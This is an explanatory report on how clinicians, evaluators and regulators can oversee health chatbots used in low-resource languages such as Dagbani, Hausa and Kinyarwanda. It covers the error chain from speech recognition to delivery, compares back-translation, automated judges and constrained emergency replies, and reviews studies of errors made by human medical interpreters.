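# Overseeing Clinical Language Models When the Overseers Do Not Speak the Patients' Language

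## How a patient's words reach a clinical language model, and who checks the answer

A clinical language model is a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, used for health questions. Some are general-purpose models given instructions for one clinic or programme, and others have been trained further on medical text. Patients and health workers now use them in Swahili, Hausa, Hindi, Twi and many other languages. In July 2026 hundreds of millions of people a week were asking ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). PROMPTS, a service in Kenya that answers pregnant women and new mothers by text message, was receiving 15,000 questions a day in September, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026).

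An overseer is whoever has to answer for what these systems tell people, whether a clinician, a programme manager, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Many overseers cannot read the conversations they are responsible for. A doctor who reads English but not Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, can form a fair opinion of an English chatbot by reading fifty exchanges from its log, but cannot tell a sound answer from a dangerous one in fifty Dagbani exchanges.

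Dagbani has several million speakers but is a low-resource language, meaning that there is little digital text or speech on which to train or test a model. When Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) looked for transcribed speech in Dagbani and two other Ghanaian languages, Twi and Ewe, the largest good collection they could find was recordings of the Bible. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, they trained speech recognition software on these recordings and then tested it on young people's health vocabulary, including terms for contraception.

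### Three uses

Some tools work from a clinician's notes. A nurse or doctor talks to the patient, examines her and types up the findings, and the model comments on the diagnosis or treatment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports on one such tool, which researchers studied at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. If the patient speaks another language and the notes are in English, a person has translated her words before the model receives them.

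Ambient scribes, which record the consultation and draft the note, bring the language problem back. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions there: relatives who speak for the patient, two languages in one sentence, noisy rooms, and doctors in government hospitals who see more than 200 outpatients a day for about two minutes each. If the software attributes a remark to the wrong speaker, a patient's complaint can enter the record as a doctor's finding. The doctor heard the conversation and could correct the note, but has little time to do so when each consultation lasts about two minutes.

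Other tools advise community health workers, who are recruited locally, receive short training and are often a household's first contact with care. Rwanda alone has 58,000, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In India, ASHABot answers questions from ASHAs, the community workers who connect households with the public health system. A worker who knows the family can notice that an answer does not fit. But Wadhwa et al. (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, point to the risk that workers defer to the software and discount what they know themselves.

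Other services answer patients directly, by text message, WhatsApp or voice. PROMPTS is one, and allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) describes another, a Zimbabwean app that answers questions about pregnancy and childbirth. In these services the patient may be the first person to read the answer, and she asked because she did not know it. Most of the difficulty of oversight is easiest to see here, so the example below is of this kind.

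### One message, step by step

In this constructed case, a woman 34 weeks pregnant records a voice message in her own language that would translate as, "Since last night my head hurts very badly and I cannot see clearly. Is this normal?" A severe headache with blurred vision in late pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure that can kill both mother and child. The right answer is to tell her to go to a hospital now.

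Software turns the patient's speech into text and often translates it into English before passing it to the language model. Software then translates the answer back if needed, and the patient receives it as a synthetic voice or a text message. Some models take in and produce speech directly, but *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which presents a collection of spoken health dialogues in several languages, describes them as not yet robust enough for extended conversation across languages.

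**Speech recognition.** If the software dropped one short word, "I cannot see clearly" could become "I can see clearly". Every later step would then work from the wrong message, even if it made no further errors. An overseer who reads only English would see a pregnant woman with a headache and good eyesight, and a mild answer that fits that description. Such errors also happen in English. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives an example in which a patient said an eye was "not painful, just a bit gritty" and the transcript kept only "painful".

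Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, barely reflects such a loss. It counts the words that the software changes, drops or adds, as a share of the words spoken, so a lost "not" counts the same as a lost "um". In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 272 simulated English consultations through the recogniser Whisper-large-v3, with and without background noise, and passed the transcripts to the same language model, Qwen3-235B. Steady noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs. In one example, the transcript gave the duration of a patient's pain as two days instead of two hours.

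Speech recognition is far less accurate for low-resource languages. On recordings about adolescent health, the best recogniser that Moore and colleagues benchmarked for each of their three languages had a word error rate between 56% and 64%. The samples were small, at 50 recordings per language, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain such high error rates.

**Translation into English.** Many systems use machine translation, software that converts text from one language to another, so that they can do the intermediate processing in English. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes a basic version of this design in a Hindi assistant for farmers. The assistant transcribes the farmer's speech, translates the Hindi text into English, does the rest of the processing in English, and delivers the reply as Hindi speech.

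Suppose the woman used a local idiom for blurred vision and the translation came out as "my eyes are tired". The overseer would read a fluent English sentence with nothing odd about it. Real symptom words can be mistranslated in this way. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), which tested three WhatsApp health chatbots, notes that the Hindi "jee-ghabrana" literally means nausea, but people also use it for feeling unwell in general. *MATRI* (2026) compared designs for an Indian maternal-health assistant and found that translating the question before searching the medical reference material made the answers less correct and less safe. The assistant searches with the patient's original words instead.

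That choice may well serve patients better, but it leaves the overseer with less text they can read. When the model works directly in the patient's language, there is no English version of the exchange until someone translates it for the overseer. Errors in that translation do not harm the patient directly, but they can make a bad answer look sound to the overseer, or the reverse.

**The model's answer.** Suppose the message arrives intact, but the model replies that headaches are common in late pregnancy and that the patient should rest and drink water. An English-speaking clinician who reads this exchange will catch the mistake at once. This is the only error in the chain that a clinician can catch knowing only English, and even then the clinician has to read past the first reply.

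Mittal and colleagues tested the chatbots in conversations of up to ten exchanges with simulated patients. In one scenario, the patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had a headache and blurry vision. The chatbots generally recognised emergencies at first and told the patient to get care. When the patient then played the symptom down without adding any medical information, they often dropped that advice. The Kenyan service, which had one version built on ChatGPT and another on Google's medical model MedGemma, initially maintained its urgent advice under this pressure in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After the developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software, it did so in all 9.

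Errors can enter when the model's answer is translated back into the patient's language. For example, the model correctly writes, "Go to the hospital now, even if the headache goes away," but the translation tells the patient to go to the hospital if the headache does not go away, so she waits. The overseer's log holds the English original, which is what a careful obstetrician would want to see. An English reader can do nothing about this error without some view of the text the patient received.

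**Delivery.** A correct translation can still reach the patient incomplete or garbled. A long text message might lose its second half, including the word "hospital", or a synthetic voice might mangle the word. The log would still show the complete text, marked as sent. In May 2026, Moore and colleagues tested KasaHealth, a voice service for adolescents, with 50 people in Ghana. Of these, 58% rated the synthetic voice good or excellent, the lowest rating of any component. In Twi, the voice stretched vowels, pronouncing "anaa" as "anaaaaa".

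The ordinary software around a model can also cause an emergency to be missed. In the Kenyan chatbot, a routing rule closed the session when the user sent a polite "sawa" (Swahili for "okay") or "thanks", even if a safety concern was still open. Another rule sent the case for clinical review and returned the user to the main menu. When a simulated mother then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, her message reached neither the model nor a person. Mittal and colleagues point out that nobody can distinguish such faults from the model's own by reading the transcript.

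Small losses add up along a chain like this. If each of five steps kept the meaning of 95 messages in 100, and the errors were independent, about 77 in 100 would come through intact. Real errors are not independent, because a noisy recording in a rural dialect is hard at every step, while a good model can sometimes guess what a garbled transcript meant. Tests of single components therefore cannot show how the whole system performs, and Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, found that most of the reviewed studies of spoken systems had not tested the whole. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a scheme, not yet tried in practice, that would follow the message from what the patient says to what she understands and is able to do,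 and would let a single missed danger sign block deployment however good the averages are.

### Who cannot read what

The overseer in the headache case was simply someone who reads English. Actual overseers lack the language in different ways.

A clinician who trained in English may speak enough of the local language to shop but not know how people there describe a fit or a discharge. These descriptions vary widely. *AmarDoctor* (2025) describes a Bengali health app whose makers matched 908 symptoms to more than 3,237 everyday wordings, including some from the Sylheti and Chittagonian dialects. Users of the Indian chatbot in Mittal and colleagues' study often wrote Hindi in Latin letters with English mixed in. The version built on MedGemma consistently missed short qualifiers that determined eligibility for the programme, such as the Hindi for "only for a week". The ability to read patients'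 language is therefore a matter of degree, and even a fluent reader from the capital may be a poor judge of messages from a border district.

Ghana has more than 80 languages. Its regulators doubtless speak many of them, but no agency can keep a medically competent reader for each, and approving a product in Twi gives them little evidence about how it performs in Ewe. They also cannot easily rely on shared tests. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India and found that each relied mainly on its own private data and measures, which leaves regulators and hospitals without a common standard.

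Developers and funders are often even further away. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). In Rwanda, it has launched the $50 million Horizon 1000 health initiative with OpenAI (allAfrica, 2026, *Rwanda*). People who decide on such sums from abroad will mostly work from English summaries, which will have gaps wherever their compilers could not read the original. Some developers are closer, such as the Ghanaian group that built KasaHealth.

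### What an overseer has to catch

The mistakes in the headache case belong to four kinds, and they call for different checks.

A misunderstood question can produce an answer that is medically correct but useless to the patient. Checking the answer will not reveal the misunderstanding, so someone has to compare the model's input with what the patient said or wrote.

**Wrong medicine** is advice that would be wrong in any language. A clinician with a faithful translation can spot it, but patients usually cannot. KasaHealth's testers gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health conversations they rated, but their approval is only weak evidence that the answers were right.

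**Wrong wording** means that sound advice becomes false, obscure or absurd in the patient's language. The same testers judged this more harshly. They flagged 29 translations and marked 18 of them as simply bad. They also found English health terms with no local equivalent. Only someone who knows the language can judge the wording directly.

A **missed emergency** is an urgent message that the system treats as routine. It can follow from any of the other three, but it needs its own check because it leaves little trace. The safeguard is escalation, which means passing the message to a human clinician or answering it with an emergency reply that experts wrote in advance. An overseer who reviews only escalated messages won't see the emergencies that the system missed. On a service the size of PROMPTS, which flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent, any missed emergencies would be among the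 roughly 14,000 messages a day that are not flagged.

Any of these can be minor or serious. A critical error is one that could plausibly cause clinical harm if the patient or health worker acted on it.

Testing only in English can miss a collapse in a model's performance in other languages. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested a model on 540 matched women's health items in English, French and Arabic, before and after further training. In English, the model wrongly labelled 71.8% of "see a doctor" cases as routine before the training and 71.1% after. In French and Arabic, that share rose from about 63% to 99.4%, or roughly 173 of 174 cases. The model's consistency scores in those two languages also rose, because it was now calling nearly everything routine. The strongest current models may not fail so badly. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two fluent Hausa speakers scored answers to matched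 English and Hausa questions and judged none of the frontier model's answers harmful in either language. The paper's warning is about the small models that clinics can run on their own machines.

The most direct remedy is a bilingual reviewer, who reads both the patients' language and the overseers' and checks the system's answers. Where no such person is available, overseers have three substitutes. The first is back-translation, which turns a translation back into the original language so that someone who knows only that language can compare the two texts. In the headache case, it could expose the faulty hospital advice, provided that the second translation did not correct the first one's error. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) tested eight languages for a subtler weakness, which is that a back-translation can look perfect because the translator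 left the English medical terms in place. The second substitute is quality estimation software, which scores a translation without needing a correct version for comparison. The third is an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Mittal and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also simulated the patients, to grade more than 5,000 turns of conversation, and clinical practitioners reviewed the main findings.

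## Four views on how to check a system one cannot read

People who work on this problem disagree about how well back-translation, quality estimation and automated judges can substitute for a bilingual reviewer, and their views depend a good deal on where they work. Interpreting scholars in the United States are thinking of hospitals that could call an interpreter but may be tempted not to, while researchers in Rwanda have to consider a whole country's community health workers. Some of the people quoted here write mainly about interpreters or translated discharge notes, so their arguments apply only indirectly to health chatbots.

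### Only people who speak the language can check

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) is a US non-profit that publishes standards for medical interpreters. Its *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare* (2025) urges Congress to recognise qualified human interpreters and translators as indispensable. The comment describes AI interpreting as a tempting "quick fix" when no interpreter is available.

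*Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (Roat, 2024) lists what a good interpreter does besides translating. She finds out beforehand what the consultation is for, steps in when something sounds contradictory, watches the listener for signs of confusion, corrects her own mistakes, and speaks up if the patient is in immediate danger. Most of this checking happens during the conversation, so an overseer who reads a log the next day is too late to do it, even if she knows both languages.

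Machine translation also has the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient who describes chest tightness with an idiom. The software translates it literally, "pressure" becomes "discomfort", and the clinician delays further tests. A professional interpreter would have asked the patient what she meant.

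If this is right, an English-speaking clinician who signs off English summaries is hardly overseeing the system. A useful test from Briva-Iglesias is whether the humans involved can detect and correct a serious failure. A symbolic human presence does not pass it. He does not want to keep AI out of multilingual care, and neither does Lopez Vera. His literature review found the strongest evidence for having people edit machine translations, and he expects language professionals to keep working as reviewers and to take the hard cases.

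All this depends on finding such people who also know the right variety of the language. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system. One navigator, a native Spanish speaker from Mexico, struggled to talk about seizures with a Guatemalan student who described his condition as "falling asleep". Other Guatemalan patients ask for a Spanish interpreter because one is easier to get, even when this is bound to cause misunderstandings. Clinics can also prevent interpreters from doing what Roat values most. One clinic required interpreters to translate word for word and did not let them step in when they noticed a misunderstanding.

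Even with excellent reviewers, this arrangement is poor at catching missed emergencies on a large service. A nurse who reads Swahili perfectly will not finish reading a day's messages to PROMPTS, and the woman with the headache and blurred vision needs an answer the same night.

### With the right aids, overseers can check well enough

Researchers on machine translation in medicine start from what doctors already do. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) notes that doctors use Google Translate for emergency department discharge instructions, the notes on diagnosis and medicines that patients take home. Even when an interpreter has explained everything in person, a written version helps patients remember it. A doctor may therefore have a Chinese translation that she cannot read and must decide whether to give it to the patient.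 She can't wait for a translator if none is coming, and some evidence about the translation would help her decide.

Translation scholars have long warned against using back-translation to judge a translation, since translating the text back can add new errors and hide the original ones. Mehandru and colleagues tested the method with physicians who knew no Chinese and concluded that the warning goes too far. Back-translation helped the physicians catch the more dangerous errors, while quality estimation improved their decisions overall. The researchers suggest combining the two.

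*AskQE* (2025) describes a newer aid for this comparison, software that writes questions about the original English text and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. In the headache case, it might ask when the patient should go to the hospital. The answer from the original is "now, even if the headache goes away", and the answer from the back-translation is "if the headache does not go away". A clinician who sees those answers side by side can tell that something is wrong without knowing the patient's language.

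Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested this and other aids on English speakers with little or no Spanish. For each translation, participants chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing". The second option makes the aids a way to ration bilingual reviewers, a more modest aim than replacing them.

In these experiments, the overseer could read the original because it was in English. When a patient writes in another language, the clinician sees an English translation and cannot read the original to check it. The aids therefore help least when the system has misunderstood the question. If "I cannot see clearly" has already become "I can see clearly", translating the English sentence into the patient's language and back will only confirm the mistake.

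The approach also assumes that the software translates reasonably well in both directions. Mehandru and colleagues studied only English and Chinese, and they say it is unclear whether their findings hold for languages with little training data. For those languages, a garbled back-translation may mean that the patient's text is bad, or only that the software translated it back badly.

### Automated judges have to carry the routine load

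Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) do not think expert grading can last as a way to oversee a live service, because of the volume of questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, they had experts grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. They estimate that grading just one question per worker per working day would cost the country more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their own evaluators. Expert grading remains their gold standard for research.

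Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, add two reasons that more money would not remove. A language model may answer the same question differently tomorrow, so a good test result before launch does not guarantee good answers later, and a person or a program has to keep checking for as long as the service runs. Clinicians also disagree about how to grade the same answer, which makes it unclear whose standard the system should meet. Software tends to give the same answer the same grade each time.

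This team has argued most directly for automated judges, but it has also published some of the best reasons not to rely on them yet. Rutunda and colleagues ask researchers to develop and validate automated evaluation, and they do not say that it is ready. When Williams and colleagues tested five automated judges from 2025, none matched the clinicians on even half of the grading criteria, and most did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

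Others give the software a smaller role. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which concerns patients' questions about surgery, presents the judge as a possible way to screen cases and decide which ones people should review first. *Artificial Authority* likewise limits automated judges to supporting human evaluation. On a service the size of PROMPTS, a judge could screen every message, and people would read the few hundred it flagged as doubtful.

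*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* states that a judge has to agree with experts under the conditions in which people will use it, and even this modest role depends on that. Agreement with doctors about English summaries does not show that a judge can grade Hausa ones. The worst case is a mistake that the model and the judge share. Both have probably learned Hausa from much the same small stock of text, so an idiom that misleads the model may well mislead the judge, which then gives a good mark to an answer to the wrong question. The judge can miss clumsy or absurd wording for the same reason. The only way to detect these shared mistakes is for someone who reads Hausa to grade a sample, so this approach needs bilingual reviewers too, though fewer of them.

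### Limit what the system may say, and measure what happens to patients

Designers can also reduce how much of a service needs reading. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp service for pregnant women in India who write in English, Hindi or Assamese. The chatbot does not diagnose or prescribe. Before the language model writes anything, simpler software checks for danger signs, taking the stage of pregnancy into account. For example, it treats a severe headache with disturbed vision as a crisis during pregnancy and as a reason for same-day care after the birth. If the software finds a danger sign, the woman receives an emergency reply written by experts. The language model answers the remaining questions from vetted guidelines and can still escalate.

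Jha and colleagues argue that unsafe outcomes often come from choosing the wrong kind of response, such as an informative chat about headaches when the woman should be on her way to the hospital. The medical facts in such a chat may all be correct. The design also helps an overseer who cannot read Assamese. Unlike a language model's endlessly varied answers, the emergency replies are few and fixed, so a bilingual clinician can check them all once, and the overseer then knows what a woman in danger will read.

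The other half of this approach is to measure outcomes. If more women with danger signs reach a hospital in time, the service is working, even if a linguist would find fault with some of its sentences. Although Rutunda and colleagues are interested in automated evaluation, they also say that confirming the models' promise will take field studies that measure health outcomes. However, outcomes alone can fail to show why a service failed. A trial could show that women were no better off without showing that the speech recognition had been dropping the word "not". The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) warns that technical teams often overlook impact, while those who measure impact may neglect the technology.

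The design assumes that software can recognise a danger sign in the patient's own words, and that a clinic is open when she gets there. When a woman does not name her symptom outright, the software compares an English translation of her message with a list of emergency symptoms, so a bad translation can make it miss an emergency. When Jha and colleagues evaluated the system, the emergency replies were still in English, which lowered its scores for answering in the user's language and persuaded the team that it needed local versions.

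Bad advice that looks routine is the hardest failure for this approach to handle. A wrong answer about iron tablets sets off no alarm, and the harm may be too slight or too rare to show up in a trial.

### Combining the approaches

Most of these people already use some of one another's methods. Ki and colleagues send doubtful translations to a bilingual reviewer. Jha and colleagues used an automated judge to compare versions of their chatbot and left the final safety assessment to clinicians. Several Californian health organisations have tried AI translation tools, and the California Health Care Foundation's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026) describes possible efficiency gains when such tools are used with structured human oversight.

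A maternal health service might combine all four approaches. Bilingual clinicians check the emergency replies before launch. When a message mentions a danger sign, software sends one of those replies and alerts a nurse. An automated judge screens the other exchanges and flags the doubtful ones, which an English-speaking doctor examines using back-translation. Anything she cannot settle goes to a bilingual reviewer, who also reads a random sample of the unflagged exchanges to find what the other checks miss. The programme then checks whether the women it sent to hospital arrived.

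Adding such layers protects patients less if they all rely on the same English translation. When a translation error makes it appear that the woman can see clearly, the danger-sign software, the judge and the doctor all miss the problem. A bilingual reviewer who listens to the original recording has independent evidence. Combining the approaches can therefore save many hours of bilingual review, but some will probably still be needed.

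### Where they part

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If translation into English loses little, a clinician with a good English log can do much of the checking, and the case for bilingual review of everything weakens. If it loses a lot, every check that relies on a translation will miss some of what the patient or the system said, including the symptom matching in the Indian chatbot. It also matters whether reviewers who don't know the language catch critical errors when they have an aid, which few experiments have tested. Automated judges have to be tested in each language before they can be trusted, and the results may change with each new model.

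Nobody would use substitutes for bilingual review if it were cheap. The Rwandan cost estimate is for grading every question, but a programme that graded only a sample would pay far less.

People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to switch a system on. Suppose a Hausa chatbot misses one emergency in ten. It may fail if it is required to do as well as a trained nurse, but it may still be a great improvement on what a woman in a village with no clinic has now.

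### A fixed safety standard or the care patients get now

Lopez Vera favors a fixed standard, arguing that if hospitals routinely use AI in place of qualified interpreters, a lower standard of care becomes normal for patients who do not speak the majority language. Lopez Vera expressly sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreter and focuses on the danger that it becomes an accepted substitute. This could happen because a hospital with a cheap tool has less reason to hire interpreters, so the shortage used to justify the tool could become permanent.

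Briva-Iglesias wants explicit thresholds that digital tools must meet before they may replace professional services. Otherwise, he fears, speakers of widely spoken languages will get a good service and everyone else a poor one. He cites the inverse care law, the observation that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. Judging chatbots against existing care would build that pattern into the safety standard, because a chatbot would be allowed more mistakes where the local clinic is worse. NCIHC adds that language access is a civil right. On that view, a patient is still owed more if the service she gets is only slightly better than nothing.

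Another practical objection to using existing care as the yardstick is that it is seldom "no care". Without the chatbot, the woman with the headache might have asked a neighbour or a midwife, who might have told her to go to the hospital. A calm but wrong answer from the chatbot can keep someone at home who would otherwise have gone.

The case for comparing a system with existing care begins with people who currently have no service. Before Jha and colleagues built their chatbot, women on the same Indian platform were typing in questions that its scripted service could not answer, and the researchers had 781 of these to work with. Many of the women also faced long journeys, high costs or a shortage of qualified staff. The navigators Huang and colleagues interviewed described many problems with technology but generally agreed that AI could fill in when no interpreter was available. Opinion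 is divided. In CSA Research survey results presented by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, 44% of 2,256 answers were in agreement that a machine interpreter is better than none. Only 9% of answers were in agreement that machines already match qualified interpreters in complex conversations or soon will, so people can doubt that a machine is as good as a qualified interpreter and still prefer it to having none.

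Proponents of this view argue that withholding a service can also hurt people, although that harm is not logged and so cannot be audited. Human care has errors too, and NCIHC itself acknowledges that professional interpreters sometimes leave things out. If regulators hold software to a standard that local clinicians do not meet, they may leave patients with worse care.

The Rwandan study offers the most direct evidence for this position. Five models, all since replaced, outscored local general practitioners and nurses on all 11 criteria. Gemini-2-Flash beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The four models that produced usable answers in Kinyarwanda also outscored the clinicians in that language.

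This support is weaker than it looks. Rutunda and colleagues asked the clinicians to write the advice that a health worker might get from a remote advice service if one existed. Without such a service, she relies on her own judgement, which nobody graded. The clinicians also wrote briefly and lost marks for omissions, while the graders seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers. Average scores also reveal little about the worst answers, which a fixed safety standard is mainly meant to prevent.

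Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the system would replace. Lopez Vera writes about a country where, according to CHCF, the federal health department already says that AI cannot substitute for a human interpreter in clinical conversations. Where a clinic can call an interpreter, interpreters are part of existing care, and a tool that does their job worse fails both tests. Jha and colleagues and Rutunda and colleagues are concerned with people who might otherwise get no timely answer.

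Those people still face the hard question of whether some failures should be enough to stop a service that does more good than harm overall. Under Hussein's proposal, a single missed danger sign could block deployment. The same rule would probably close most telephone lines staffed by nurses. With no limit, a programme could go on reassuring thousands of women while a few of them died at home. It seems more defensible to set a maximum rate of missed emergencies for each language, and then compare any system that meets it with the care available locally. Programmes would have to repeat the comparison as that care improved, since a chatbot that does better than a clinic with no staff may not do better than a nurse hired to work there.

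## What studies of medical interpreters show about unnoticed errors

In many clinics, the local care that a language model would have to improve on already depends on someone interpreting. A doctor asks a question in English, a cleaner or the patient's daughter translates it, and the doctor writes down the translated answer. The doctor is responsible for that note but has no way of checking it. Researchers were recording and studying such visits long before medical chatbots existed, so error counts are available.

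An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who steps in to interpret. The practice was once routine in rich countries too. Around 1995, according to *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, professionals interpreted in only 15% of US medical encounters with patients who spoke little English. Ad hoc interpreters covered another 39%, and the remaining 46% had no language help.

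### Counting the errors

Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) describe the usual method in full in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*. They recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public clinic in California in 2005 and had the recordings transcribed. Bilingual coders, who did not know what kind of interpreter each patient had used, divided the talk into segments and marked each as accurate or as containing a particular type of error. Two coders who were doctors then rated how much each error could have affected the patient's care.

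Omissions made up 65% of the errors. Interpreters also added things, substituted one meaning for another, inserted their own opinions, or answered questions themselves instead of passing them on. Another type of error, false fluency, is the use of a wrong or invented word. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of calling an ear an "ear-o" instead of an "oreja". In the Californian recordings, an interpreter misstated a normal blood pressure of 100 over 60 as 100 over 610 and told the patient that this was normal.

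Two of the more serious errors would have been hard for the clinician to spot. One patient said his chest did not hurt but he could not breathe when he walked fast, and the interpreter reported chest pain. In another visit, the doctor prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which could raise the daily dose from four grams to six.

These ratings describe the harm an error could have caused. The coders did not follow up with patients, so evidence of actual harm comes from other kinds of study. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* (Chauhan, Walton and colleagues, 2020) reviews one that analysed 1,083 incident reports from US hospitals. Among patients with limited English, 49.1% of the reported events caused physical harm, compared with 29.5% among English speakers. Incident reports include only the events that somebody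 noticed. Another study in the review found no clear increase in serious medical events among hospitalised children whose families asked for an interpreter, except in Spanish-speaking families, where the risk was about double.

### Professionals, relatives and nobody

Flores and colleagues produced the best-known counts, which Chauhan and colleagues also summarise. The first, from 2003, covered 13 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to US paediatric services, and 63% of the interpreting errors had a potential clinical consequence. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on how much antibiotic to give and for how long. One told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children normally swallow, into both her child's ears. The doctor would have heard nothing in English to suggest a mistake.

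In 2012 the same group reported on 57 visits to two paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. KFF Health News puts the total at 1,884 errors, of which 18% had potential consequences. The share was 12% in the 20 visits with professional interpreters, 22% in the 27 with ad hoc interpreters and 20% in the 10 with no interpreter.

These percentages are shares of all errors, so they do not show how many dangerous errors a patient is exposed to in one visit. An interpreter who makes 100 errors, 12 of them dangerous, is worse than one who makes 20 errors, 4 of them dangerous, even though the dangerous share is 12% for the first and 20% for the second.

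In the Californian study, ad hoc interpreters got 54% of segments wrong, while professionals got 25% wrong in the room and 23% wrong over video. The doctors rated 8% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors as moderately or highly significant, compared with 3% for professionals in the room and 7% for those on video, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the study's figures gives about five significant errors per visit with an ad hoc interpreter and about one with a professional. That ratio is rough, since only five visits had an ad hoc interpreter (four adult children and a nurse). The paper also states that professionals in the room were significantly less likely to make a clinically significant error, but the confidence interval it gives is consistent with no difference.

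The 2012 figures for ad hoc interpreters and for no interpreter are similar, but they leave out whatever the patient never managed to say. They therefore do not mean that using a relative is as bad as having no interpreter.

### Hospitals where anyone may interpret

Spanish in California is an easy case because hospitals there can find professional interpreters. *Do not lose your patient in translation*, a guide for primary care in South Africa, points out that the national health staffing strategy for 2030 does not mention interpreters. Few psychiatrists in the country speak an African language other than Afrikaans, so they ask whoever is nearby to interpret.

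Security guards often interpret at one psychiatric hospital in the Western Cape. Hanft-Robert, Shongwe and colleagues (2024), in *‘The doctor doesn’t understand Xhosa and the service user doesn’t understand English’*, interviewed 18 mental health workers and 12 guards there. Staff knew that the arrangement was poor but relied on it heavily. Some formal interpreting was available, but some staff had not heard of it and others found booking too slow. When a patient's family arrives unannounced with information a doctor has been seeking for weeks, nobody wants to send them away until an interpreter is free. Interpreting also takes guards away from guarding the ward.

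For *The potential consequences of informal interpreting practices for assessment of patients* (2014), Kilian, Swartz and colleagues recorded 13 psychiatric evaluations in 2010 in which health workers or household aides interpreted. Two specialists in African languages checked the transcripts and translations, and a senior psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist then judged every error independently. The team found 57 errors and rated 46% of them as likely to affect the purpose of the session. These errors tended to make the patient look more ill.

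A related thesis, Kilian's (2013) *Interpreting within a South African psychiatric hospital*, shows more clearly how that can happen. Psychiatrists want to know whether a patient understands that he is ill. Some patients did understand and said so in isiXhosa, but the interpreter's version made it seem that they didn't. In 12 other interviews, which had no interpreter, patients with limited English had great difficulty making themselves understood. Ad hoc interpreters got in the way in most of the interviews they took part in, but helped in some.

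Ghanaian nurses "shop" for interpreters, according to *Achieving Universal Healthcare Coverage in a Multilingual Care Setting*. They try other wards, then ask cleaners, visitors and other patients. In February 2022 a woman came to a labour ward with her mother. Neither understood English and none of the nurses on duty spoke Dagbani, so the nurses asked the researcher observing them to interpret.

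Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, recorded 20 Azeri-speaking patients in the emergency departments of two Tehran hospitals. A researcher who knew no Azeri took each history in Persian, and a relative of the patient interpreted. Two Azeri-speaking physicians then listened to the recordings. The first counted 61 errors and considered 22 important; the second counted 66 and considered 23 important. For both physicians, the proportion considered important was a little over a third, although the proportion is given as about half in the paper's discussion.

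Of the first physician's 61 errors, 50 occurred on the way from the patient to the doctor. Most were additions, and every relative who lived with the patient added something. This is understandable, since a son who has watched his father's illness for a year thinks he knows the answer. Errors in this direction are also more worrying for an overseer. A wrong instruction may come to light when the patient takes her tablets oddly, but an invented symptom enters the record as the patient's own statement, and later readers take it as such.

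Total error counts should not be compared between studies. The counts are roughly 33 per visit in Massachusetts, 27 in California, four in South Africa and three in Tehran. Accuracy alone surely does not explain why the count for California's mostly professional interpreters was nine times that for relatives interpreting in Tehran. The visits differed in length, and the researchers divided up speech differently and looked for different things. The figures are useful only for comparing interpreters within one study, and the same will be true of any error rate for a language model.

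### What clinicians notice

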